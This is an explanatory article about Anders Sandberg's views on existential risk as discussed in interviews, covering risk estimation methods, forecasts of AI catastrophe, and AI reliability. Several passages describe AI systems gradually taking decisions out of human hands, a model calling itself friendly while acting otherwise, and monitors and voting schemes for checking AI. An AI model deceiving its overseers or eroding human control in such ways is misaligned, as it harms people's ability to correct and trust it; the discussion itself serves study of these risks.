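# Ben Yeoh's interview with Anders Sandberg on existential risk and AI

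## What is this interview, and who are the two people in it?

*Ben Yeoh Chats* is a long-form interview podcast that Ben Yeoh, an investor and playwright in the UK, makes as a personal project. He interviewed Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival and the prospects of the distant future. They discussed existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its chance of a good long-term future. They also discussed transhumanism, the long-term future, and how artificial intelligence fits among other catastrophic risks.

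Yeoh and Sandberg probably spoke between 2021 and 2024, because Yeoh's podcast, *Ben Yeoh Chats*, was in its first season in June 2021 and Sandberg's Oxford institute closed in 2024. The podcast's directory listing, which covers episodes from about mid-2024 to 26 February 2026, does not include Sandberg, which fits that range. An early selection of interviews on Yeoh's website, under Then Do Better's *Podcast*, also omits him, but it is too short to narrow the date further. No recording or transcript has surfaced, so the interview's length, running order and wording remain unknown.

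### Yeoh and his podcast

Yeoh interviews people he is curious about, and their backgrounds vary widely. Between 2024 and 2026 he spoke to the data researcher Hannah Ritchie about climate, the retired police officer Robert Beckley about the Hillsborough stadium disaster, the reporter Tim Mak about daily life in wartime Kyiv, and the philosopher Ruth Chang about hard choices.

Yeoh's work as an investor and a playwright shows in his questions. In *Alex Petropoulos*, an interview with one of the writers of a speculative story about Europe and AI, Yeoh (2026) complained about funders who boast of taking high risks and then report that two thirds of their projects succeeded. He argued that if the risks had been even moderately high, no more than about one project in ten should have worked, as in drug development or venture capital. In the same interview, he asked whether fiction moves policymakers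 better than a forty-page paper that three people read.

Yeoh was also wary of expected value, which researchers on existential risk use heavily. It is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion lives comes to eight million expected deaths, which is why a small probability of extinction can outweigh a near-certain smaller disaster. He thought that people who know about expected value apply it to too much of their lives, and that most other people never think about it.

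He tended to be hopeful about catastrophic risk in general. He told Petropoulos that over the previous ten or twenty years the middle scenario for global warming had fallen from around four degrees to between two and three, and that much of the risk of unlikely but extreme outcomes had gone. He conceded that AI has its own risk of extreme outcomes, which makes the comparison inexact, but still called himself cautiously optimistic. The concession is important because warming is gradual enough for governments to measure it and correct course, while some of the AI dangers that worry researchers might allow no second attempt.

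Yeoh tends to skip the biography and open with a specific question. He asked Petropoulos which of the story's imagined events was most likely to come true by 2031, and he began *Ruth Chang* (Yeoh, 2024) by asking whether Taylor Swift or Paul McCartney was better. Towards the end, he often names a few topics, such as universal basic income or prediction markets, and the guest rates each as overrated or underrated. Then he asks about current projects and for advice. The pattern is loose, and the contents list for the Chang interview doesn't include a rating round. Yeoh makes his transcripts with the help of AI and warns that they contain errors. In one of them, Chang appears to talk about "cheating diabetes" where she plainly meant treating it.

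The documented interview most similar to Sandberg's is *Leopold Aschenbrenner on existential risk, German Culture, Valedictorian efficiency*, which Yeoh released on 23 June 2021 as the eighth episode of his first season. It lasts an hour and 48 minutes. Aschenbrenner had entered Columbia University at 15 and had just graduated at the top of his class, and he was doing research at the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group concerned with the long-term future. His summary of the interview, *podcast with ben yeoh* on For Our Posterity, lists among its topics why climate change is somewhat overrated and why AI "might be less transformative than some think". The interview came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when a thoughtful person close to the field could still comfortably hold that view of AI. Aschenbrenner later became one of the best-known forecasters of very rapid AI progress.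 The date of Sandberg's interview is unknown, so it may or may not come from the same period.

### Sandberg and the Future of Humanity Institute

Sandberg's background is in computer science, neuroscience and medical engineering, according to his biography at Oxford's Big Data Institute. He earned his doctorate at Stockholm University in computational neuroscience, which uses mathematical and computer models to study how networks of nerve cells store and process information. That training bears directly on his later interests in how far technology could improve human thinking and whether a computer could one day run a detailed copy of a particular brain.

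In Oxford he joined the institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, also a Swede, had founded in 2005 with money from the philanthropist James Martin. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* describes how Bostrom got the money in its chapter *The Misfit Prodigy*. Bostrom learned through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and he made his case to the university's development office. According to institute lore, Bostrom also sat beside Martin at a dinner and won him over with earnest talk of existential risk and transhumanism, though Bostrom himself recalls no single turning point.

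The institute studied a wide range of subjects, and Sandberg's interests were about as broad as anyone's there. Nobel Week Dialogue's *Anders Sandberg*, a biography from his time as a senior research fellow, describes his work as centred on managing "low-probability high-impact risks", the ethics of human enhancement, the capabilities of future technologies and very long-range futures. It also lists the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and public policy. The University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg* adds that he ran public outreach for a European research project on enhancement. Another of his specialities, exploratory engineering, appears in the title of a live interview from April 2023, Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures*. Exploratory engineering means working out what the laws of physics would allow someone to build,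 whether or not anyone can build it yet.

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, which Sandberg wrote with Bostrom and the philosopher Tom Douglas, gives a good sense of the institute's style. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put it on the reading list for an interview with Sandberg. The paper is about a problem that arises when several well-meaning actors can each do something alone that would affect everybody. Suppose five laboratories could each publish a method for making a virus more dangerous, and publication would do harm. Each laboratory judges independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that all five judge correctly and hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41 percent. With twenty laboratories, each still with a 10 percent chance of error, it rises to about 88 percent.

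The remedy in the paper is a principle of conformity. An actor in this position should give weight to others' restraint and lean towards what the group would decide. An obvious drawback is that the same rule would restrain a lone dissenter who happens to be right. The formula also assumes that the laboratories err independently. In reality, their researchers read the same journals and talk to each other, so the laboratories' mistakes tend to coincide, and adding more laboratories raises the danger by less than the formula implies.

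The institute did not require its researchers to agree. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a researcher there, counted work on AI among the best ways to improve the long-term future. But he thought the classic arguments for worrying about AI accidents had received too little scrutiny, given how much effort people were basing on them. He found very little writing that set out the case, apart from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and essays by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

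The institute closed in 2024. Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, where he works at the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. His research agenda seems to have changed little since the move. The introduction to his interview on Unnatural Selection's *Neurotech*, recorded after he moved, lists almost the same research topics as the Nobel Week Dialogue biography, in nearly the same order.

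Sandberg has given many other interviews. Policy Punchline's *Anders Sandberg* dates from his Oxford years and, like the conversation with Yeoh, covers existential risk. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?* (July 2025), he discussed a scenario in which AI far beyond human ability arrives by 2030.

### The vocabulary of the subject

Policy Punchline's introduction to Sandberg describes existential risks as those that concern the end of humanity and of "Earth-originating intelligent life". An asteroid large enough to kill everyone is the simplest example. The usual definition also includes disasters that people survive but never recover from, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

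A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm across the world from which humanity might still recover. The physicist Sean Carroll distinguished this from extinction in an interview on his site Preposterous Universe, where he said he did not think climate change could literally end humanity, though it could bring tremendous disruption and poverty. The distinction matters because of what happens afterwards. A pandemic that killed half of today's population would leave about four billion people, roughly as many as were alive in 1974, and their descendants could rebuild, whereas extinction would leave no descendants. The distinction can still look callous, since deaths are just as terrible for those who die in either case. Much of the argument over particular dangers, such as nuclear war, is about whether humanity could recover from them.

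Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, explains why some people give that line so much weight. Early in 2026 Yeoh talked with the grant maker Deena Mousa about how philanthropists put a price on a year of human life to compare health programmes. These calculations usually count people who are alive now or soon will be. A longtermist also counts people who might be born in 2500 or much later, and may therefore prefer a programme that slightly lowers extinction risk to a hospital that saves identifiable patients. Critics reply that nobody can check whether such a programme worked, and that people who may never exist have weaker claims than the sick.

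Transhumanism and longtermism often go together, but a person can hold either view without the other. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to extend human lives and abilities. Hear This Idea introduced Sandberg as a transhumanist, and the conversation there covered the case for ending ageing. He plans to undergo cryonics, the preservation of a person at very low temperature after legal death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

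Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Yeoh's conversation with Chang includes an example of why this is harder than it sounds. He described how British health officials must weigh saving a very premature baby, which can cost half a million to a million dollars, against treating a patient with diabetes, which costs perhaps twenty to forty thousand. Comparing only the cost per year of life would always favour the diabetic patients, but the UK has decided not to rely on that calculation alone. Yeoh then asked how AI might help with decisions like this and stay on humanity's side.

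Chang answered that today's systems can return only three useful verdicts when comparing two options, which are that the first is better, worse or equal. She thinks that many human choices fit none of these, because the options differ in kind but are close in value. She calls such options "on a par". A machine without that fourth verdict will rank one option above the other when neither is better, and some patients will suffer for it. She proposes that the machine stop at such a case and request human input. A committee would then commit the hospital to one policy, and the machine would adjust its ranking to match. She concluded that no such machine could be fully autonomous. Her example doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since a hospital could settle its policy once and leave the machine to apply it for years. But the example does expose a gap in the definition of alignment, which assumes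 that users already know what they intend, whereas those in Yeoh's hospital have not yet decided.

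## Which dangers does Sandberg take most seriously, and how does he estimate them?

Without a transcript, nobody can say how Sandberg ranked the dangers for Yeoh, but he set out his priorities in a later interview with Unnatural Selection. His main worry was AI that does not care about people, because if it took control of the future, people might never get it back. He worried next about engineered pandemics, since a few skilled people in one laboratory could make a virus far worse than natural ones, and a single accident could spread it worldwide. He also feared a global surveillance state too stable for anyone to escape. He ranked natural disasters much lower, saying that asteroid impacts are very rare and that supervolcanoes probably wouldn't kill everybody.

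He ranked the dangers on this list partly by likelihood and partly by where effort would do the most good, but he attached no probabilities to them. People create the dangers at the top, so they can also choose to limit them, whereas nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption.

### Why natural disasters rank low

The main evidence that natural risks are small is that humanity has survived them for a long time. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used that record to calculate upper limits on the yearly risk. (Toby Ord, a philosopher, was Sandberg's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute.) If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million,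 so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, which makes that figure a tighter but less certain limit.

Counting from two million years ago, when the first members of the genus *Homo* appeared, lowers the less certain limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. The method doesn't depend on a list of hazards, so it covers natural dangers nobody has discovered yet.

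Sandberg helped raise an objection to this kind of reasoning in a 2010 paper with Milan Ćirković and Nick Bostrom. Only a species that has survived can look back and count the years, so a long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a species that survived by luck would usually have a much shorter record. If species like ours typically died out within a thousand years, the rare ones that developed science in time would have done so very fast, and their record would be about a thousand years long, not 200,000. The reply fails if science always takes some fixed, very long time to develop. The researchers find that implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

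The record is almost no help in estimating dangers that our ancestors never faced. People have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945. At the one-in-ten standard, the same formula applied to those 81 years rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 35. There is no record for AI more capable than people.

The case that natural risks are small is therefore much firmer than the case that anthropogenic risks, those from human activity, are large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer a rough calculation of anthropogenic risk. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. But this result depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is assumed.

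### What if the argument is wrong?

Any very small risk estimate also depends on the argument behind it. Sandberg's best-known contribution to the subject concerns model uncertainty, the chance that this argument is itself mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. The full probability is:

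P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the risk is one in a billion if the argument is sound and 1 in 10,000 if it is flawed, and the chance that it is flawed is 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is then just under one in a billion, and the second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the one-in-a-billion figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

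A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a modest assumption. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

They divide the possible mistakes into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
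- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

The safety case for a particle collider in New York State shows how these chances add up. It put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year, but the argument needed about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw somewhere, more than a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that only survivors can observe it. Their corrected estimate was below one in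 a trillion per year, so this flaw had not hidden a danger.

Ord and colleagues accept that P(X|not-A), the risk if the argument fails, is the hardest term to estimate, but they think crude values are enough because almost any plausible guess will exceed one in a billion. They also calculate how low the term would have to be for a risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the total probability of destroying the Earth had to stay below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw had to be under 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a further argument.

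That answer mainly shifts the burden of proof and leaves much of the guesswork in place. A physicist who sees no plausible way for a collider to destroy the planet could start with a probability far below 0.15 percent. The paper relies on a similar judgement when it dismisses the worry that dropping a pencil might end the world, because no plausible mechanism connects the two. The dispute is then about which activities have such a mechanism. The Geneva collider's years of safe operation don't settle it, since a one-in-a-million danger would nearly always pass without harm.

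The paper's more useful advice is to add a second, independent argument, which can cover the cases in which the first one fails. A later study of the Geneva collider did this for black holes. It first argued that they should evaporate quickly. If they did not, the dangerous kind would still need to shed electric charge in a way that physicists think unlikely. If that reasoning failed too, the long lives of dense stars showed that such black holes could not swallow a planet quickly.

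### Prevention, response and resilience

Sandberg later applied the same idea of successive barriers to the dangers. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes three layers of protection. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and rebuild. The probability of extinction from a given hazard is p = c × g × e, where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone.

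Suppose a hypothetical virus has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, a 10 percent chance of then going global and a 1 percent chance of then causing extinction. The chance of extinction is the product of the three, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any of these probabilities halves that chance, so cutting the first from 20 to 10 percent helps as much as cutting the last from 1 to 0.5 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should ask which probability they can halve the most times for a given amount of money.

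Because the three probabilities multiply, strength in one layer can make up for weakness in another. Once a very large asteroid has hit, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so g is close to 1 and money spent on response is mostly wasted. But telescopes and deflection can reduce c, and secure food production can reduce e. Halving both cuts the risk to a quarter. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large budget should be split among them, because the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out.

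The scheme also helps explain why Sandberg worries more about AI than about viruses. A pandemic spreads in steps, which leaves time to respond, and it may miss submarine crews and isolated peoples. A hostile AI could search for survivors and anticipate their plans. Resilience would then be weak, so prevention and early response would have to make up for it.

In practice, work on one layer can affect another, which complicates the formula. Travel restrictions may slow both a pandemic and research on a treatment. A war can weaken all three layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport had sent extra planes to another, where congestion forced planes to taxi on the runway, and two of them collided.

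### How likely are these disasters?

The best-known attempt to supply the probabilities is Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from each hazard over the following hundred years.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |
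| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. His total for natural risks falls within the limit of about 1 in 8,700 a century derived from the fossil record. His figure for AI has no comparable support, and he published it more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

Professional forecasters have been far less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median chance of 0.38 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

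AI researchers gave higher figures in a large 2023 survey, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. When the organisers of that event asked their audience at Harvard a similar question, the mean was 50.5 percent, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

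Prominent individuals' estimates differ just as widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as putting it at 10 to 25 percent. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of extinction at about 50 percent. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70 percent within three years if governments and companies do nothing to regulate or slow AI.

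*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the 2023 survey question. Their answers add little independent evidence, since the models learned from text in which people had already argued over the number.

Some of this disagreement arises because the questions differ. Another example is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. But the study's examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, and humanity would survive either. The tournament's gap is harder to explain this way, because both groups were forecasting the same event.

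There are good reasons to distrust all these figures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually confident in AI's potential, and that small changes of wording can greatly change the answers. Researchers' median dates for high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour were more than 69 years apart, though the two sound similar. Sandberg is sceptical too. He told Unnatural Selection that experts' long-range predictions are often no better than chance unless they keep revising them, and that confident forecasters tend to be less accurate.

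Model uncertainty also applies here, but it can lower an estimate as well as raise it. It raises a one-in-a-billion estimate because almost any alternative is higher. But suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 50 percent and has an even chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 2 percent. The overall risk is then 26 percent, about half the original figure.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough numbers by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials, and NASA still had to decide. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision that rests on some view of the risk. In such cases, Sandberg prefers to look for measures that work acceptably across many possible futures. Better laboratory safety, for example, is worth paying for whether the risk from engineered pandemics is 1 in 30 or 1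 in 300.

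## Where does AI fit among the catastrophic risks?

AI differs from the other dangers on Sandberg's list because it can make most of them worse or better. For example, it could help someone design a virus or help researchers produce the vaccine. What he told Yeoh about this is unavailable, but he explained his thinking at length in two other interviews, one from before ChatGPT and one from July 2025.

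### A disaster in which every AI behaves well

Sandberg thinks most of the risk from AI comes from a world full of AI systems that are each fairly well aligned and not very dangerous on their own. The more familiar scenario involves a single superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is told to make paper clips and takes over the world to make more of them. Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that this is still physically possible.

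Sandberg's scenario develops slowly. Companies give their managers AI advisers, and those that follow the advice do better because it is good. The good advice includes firing managers who ignore the AI. Private individuals get assistants too. Two people's calendar programs exchange messages and suggest a useful meeting, and their owners say yes. More and more decisions come out of exchanges between programs, faster than people can follow. Each program serves its user, but nobody has chosen where the whole system is heading. Sandberg compares it to a market, which can produce bubbles and crashes that no trader wants. He imagines the price of nickel rising until AI companies mine the asteroid belt for it, without anyone being able to explain why.

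Competition makes this hard to stop, even for people who foresee it. Suppose a firm spends 5 percent of its revenue on having staff check every AI decision, in an industry where profits are 4 percent of revenue. If its competitors skip the checks, the firm loses money until it skips them too.

Gus Docker, who conducted the interview, objected that people from 1800 would also think today's world had gone off the rails. Sandberg partly agreed. He is a transhumanist and knows that many people find the future he hopes for frightening. But he answered that people arrived at values such as gender equality through a long human argument, whereas the changes in his scenario would come from programs interacting with each other.

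That distinction is not clear-cut, because Sandberg also described how Europe's kings and queens lost their power through the industrial revolution, although nobody had intended that. Labour may be a stronger difference. Every economy so far has needed human workers, which gave ordinary people some influence over it. Sandberg expects that to change once anyone who wants a lawyer can start up a thousand AI lawyers in the cloud.

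A runaway network of helpful programs could take control away from people even if no single program in it was hostile, so a laboratory that tested each program separately might find nothing wrong.

### How AI affects the other dangers

War is the clearest case of people handing over control one step at a time. In 2025 human pilots still flew most military drones, but Sandberg described software that finds the best angle and repeatedly requests permission to fire. The pilot's job shrinks to approving requests and taking the blame for mistakes. Military people had told him that they want to keep humans in the loop but would remove them if an adversary did. He thinks suspecting that an adversary might do so is enough for militaries to start developing such systems.

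Automatic decisions are often sensible. In earthquake zones, detectors signal trains to brake before the shock reaches them, and it would be foolish to wait for a human to approve. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices move too fast. Even if each new automatic decision is as well justified as these, together they could leave people with little say over a crisis.

If only a few companies run the most capable models, governments can more easily stop people from using them to engineer a pandemic, but those companies then influence what everyone can write and discuss. Sandberg gives the example of a chatbot that helps with a novel but refuses to write the sex scene, which he blames on American companies' fear of lawsuits. If people write more and more with such tools, later models will learn from text with even fewer of these scenes, and the restriction will grow stronger without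 anyone deciding that it should. Open models that anyone can run would avoid this, but they would also let more people try to make a biological weapon at home. Sandberg does not choose between the two approaches. The choice is awkward for him because he also fears a surveillance state that nobody can escape.

He also expects trouble from services that become almost free. If everyone had a digital lawyer, some people could use theirs to file frivolous lawsuits, and their targets would need their own to defend themselves. He made a similar point about email in the earlier interview. Its designers didn't think to ask an economist, who would have warned them that people will send endless messages if an extra one costs nothing.

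AI's energy use could eventually become an environmental problem. Sandberg estimates that a hundredfold increase in humanity's energy use would warm the Earth by about one degree through waste heat, even if it released no carbon dioxide. His friend Forrest Landry argues that machines will always outcompete living things in the long run, because machines tolerate a wider range of conditions. Sandberg isn't convinced, and thinks the outcome depends on who controls the machines and what they want to build.

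The same abilities could reduce other risks. Sandberg expects people to apply AI to energy, food and disease, where the demand is obvious. But ships would still take weeks to cross the Pacific and regulators would still want tests, so he thinks that even if superintelligence arrived in 2030, the world of 2040 might look surprisingly similar on the surface. Those delays would slow an AI that needed new factories, but they would matter much less in his main scenario, where the AI needs only software and people willing to take its advice.

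### What changed between the interviews

In *Answering the Fermi Question*, an episode of the Towards Data Science podcast, Harris asked Sandberg when AI would be better than people at designing machine-learning systems. Sandberg gave a very wide range, meant to have an 80 percent chance of being right. It seems to start somewhere between 2040 and 2050, though the transcript is garbled at that point, and it ends in the 2100s. He said he would start the range later than most of his colleagues. The episode probably dates from between 2020 and 2022, since Sandberg recommended a book from 2020 and neither man mentioned ChatGPT.

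Sandberg did not think that AI had to be far away, though, and he rejected the popular argument that human-level AI would need an impossible amount of energy. Some sceptics drew that conclusion because a human brain runs on 20 to 25 watts, while training a large model can take a data centre's worth of power. Sandberg replied that the two are doing different jobs. An infant learns to speak from a modest number of words over a year or two, whereas a language model takes in a large part of the internet in about a week. Better methods can also replace computing power. When somebody found a better way to search, the ratings of chess programs sometimes jumped as much as they would have from ten years of hardware progress.

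Harris also raised the question in the episode's title, whether AI might be the "great filter" that explains why we see no alien civilisations. If most civilisations destroy themselves with some technology, our own prospects are poor. Sandberg thinks the empty sky is weak evidence that they do, because scientists' estimates of how often life begins on a suitable planet differ by about a hundred powers of ten. Suppose the galaxy is equally likely to hold 20 civilisations or, because life is very rare, none besides ours. The average is ten, but an empty sky would not be surprising. AI is also an odd candidate for the filter, because a machine that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space.

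By April 2023, the discussion had shifted to current AI systems. Sandberg's live interview with Hear This Idea, at a conference in Cambridge, included the question of whether large language models were close to general intelligence.

In July 2025 he said that AI had gone from useless to helpful in his own research over the previous few months. He had tried it on earlier drafts of his book about the far future, but checking its errors had taken longer than doing the work himself. Now it could find obscure literature from a vague description. He used to be valued for knowing a little about almost everything, and he found it hilarious and unsettling that a chatbot could do the same. He thought AI might become reliable enough to transform the world "in the next few years". His forecast had clearly moved closer, but Harris had asked about a different milestone, so the two answers don't show exactly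 how far it moved.

His advice changed much less. He had told Harris that researchers should work as if powerful AI were coming soon, whatever the most likely date. Philosophers have tried for 2,500 years to agree on human values, with what he called modest results, so even twenty years would be a short time to prepare. The argument depends on it being worse to start too late, when researchers may not get another chance, than to start too early and waste some effort.

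Language models also gave Sandberg some hope about alignment. When he and others began to think about AI safety in the late 1990s, they pictured systems built on logic or on learning from rewards, which might not even grasp that humans exist. Language models learn from human writing, and he was struck by how aligned this seemed to make them. He added that a model can describe itself as friendly and law-abiding and still act otherwise.

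He also found it ironic that the industry built AI from huge, opaque neural networks, the kind his Oxford colleagues had feared. That fear was partly why many of them had hesitated over brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain into software. Researchers have begun to work out what happens inside these networks, and he finds this work exciting but very hard.

Sandberg has never thought the danger depends on machines having feelings. He told Harris about a philosopher who dismissed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because machines aren't conscious. Sandberg replied that a car can run you over without being conscious.

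### Can redundancy make AI reliable?

In the 2025 interview, Sandberg distinguishes reliability from predictability. A child can't predict what a good parent will do but can trust the parent to mean well. He wants AI to be reliable in this way, because a fully predictable system could never offer a new idea.

His argument that such reliability is possible comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. Engineers had told von Neumann that a computer bigger than ENIAC, an early electronic machine, would always be broken, because its valves failed so often. He proved that three unreliable components and a majority vote can do better than one. If each component is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three fail:

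P(majority wrong) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The designer can then treat each group of three as a single component and repeat the step.

| Error rate of each copy | Majority of three | Majority of three such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.00003% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.23% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 28.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.6% |

Voting among copies reduces errors if each copy is wrong less than 50 percent of the time, and repeating the voting can make errors as rare as anyone likes. Above 50 percent, voting makes errors more common. This threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. With many possible answers, the wrong copies may disagree with each other, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Sandberg suspects that AI has a similar threshold, but he doesn't know where it is and doubts that anybody does.

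Voting helps most on long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. An AI with a 1 percent chance of error at each step completes a hundred steps correctly only 37 percent of the time. A three-way vote at every step raises that to 97 percent and takes about three times as much computation.

The calculation assumes that the vote-counter never makes mistakes. If it errs 1 percent of the time, adding copies can't bring the final error rate much below 1 percent. Counting votes on a yes-or-no question is trivial, but choosing the best of several business plans or large programs requires a judge, which may be another AI.

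AI has advanced quickly in mathematics partly because answers there can be checked reliably. Sandberg noted that systems for hard competition problems run many attempts in parallel and select the best. A computer can check a formal proof almost without error, so one successful attempt is enough. If each attempt has only a 10 percent chance of success, fifty independent attempts will produce at least one correct proof 99.5 percent of the time. By October 2026 AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Alex Petropoulos told Yeoh in their Then Do Better interview. Petropoulos expects areas with checkable answers to keep moving faster than people think, and other areas to lag.

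For other questions, Sandberg suggests building in checks. Someone who can't follow an economic proof can run it through a proof checker. Someone given a video as evidence can show it to a second AI without telling it what question the video is meant to settle. Sandberg also likes the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to divide the work among separate systems, so that one makes plans, another only judges them, and a third carries out the chosen plan. He concedes that this still leaves risks.

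A more serious problem is that copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Suppose each copy is wrong 10 percent of the time, but half of those errors come from a blind spot that all the copies share. A majority of three is then wrong about 5.8 percent of the time, instead of the 2.8 percent expected if their errors were independent. Even a million copies could not reduce the error rate below 5 percent. If the shared flaw is a bad goal, all the copies will vote for it. Sandberg's favourite example of a reliable system, the internet, avoids much of this because it combines many kinds of equipment, and no part assumes that the others work or are even honest. The equivalent for AI would be to use models from different developers, though these would still share some blind spots because they learn from much of the same text.

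Unlike valves, AI agents might also behave differently in a group. An agent might check its work less carefully if it expected others to catch its mistakes. If working in a group raised each agent's error rate from 10 to 20 percent, a majority of three would be wrong 10.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than one agent working alone.

Sandberg told Harris that people had to invent committees, ballots and the division of powers to guard against some of the ways human institutions fail. He said they would probably need to invent many more such tools for AI.

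Docker also argued that unreliability helps keep AI agents from carrying out long plans, including harmful ones, so making them more reliable also makes them more dangerous. Sandberg agreed and said that perhaps reliability should not increase too quickly. But he saw no way to do without reliability, because an AI that is only sometimes safe is not safe. He hoped that better reliability would also produce good monitors, small AI agents that watch other systems and raise the alarm.

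### Yeoh's reasons for optimism

Yeoh told Petropoulos in October 2026 that he hears two kinds of argument about AI catastrophe. In one, a superintelligence is to people as people are to mice, and people disappear because it doesn't care about them. He said many people he knows find this too much like science fiction. In the other, a powerful tool lets people who already want to do harm do much more of it, at much lower cost. This seemed to him easier for everyone to accept because it doesn't require a superintelligence. Sandberg's scenario of many well-behaved systems fits neither argument. It is closer to what Petropoulos said about European governments, where each official takes a step that seems reasonable from their position and the result is collective failure.

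Yeoh is cautiously optimistic partly because the outlook for climate change has improved, though he admits the comparison is inexact. Governments can measure warming and correct course, but Petropoulos told Yeoh that even measuring what AI can do is badly neglected. The climate outlook also took ten to twenty years to improve, longer than Sandberg now expects AI to take to become transformative.

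There are signs that governments can react faster than that. Petropoulos said that the president of the European Commission had just warned in her yearly address about AI that helps build better AI, and that he would have laughed if anyone had predicted it a year earlier. He added that the institutions themselves had hardly changed.

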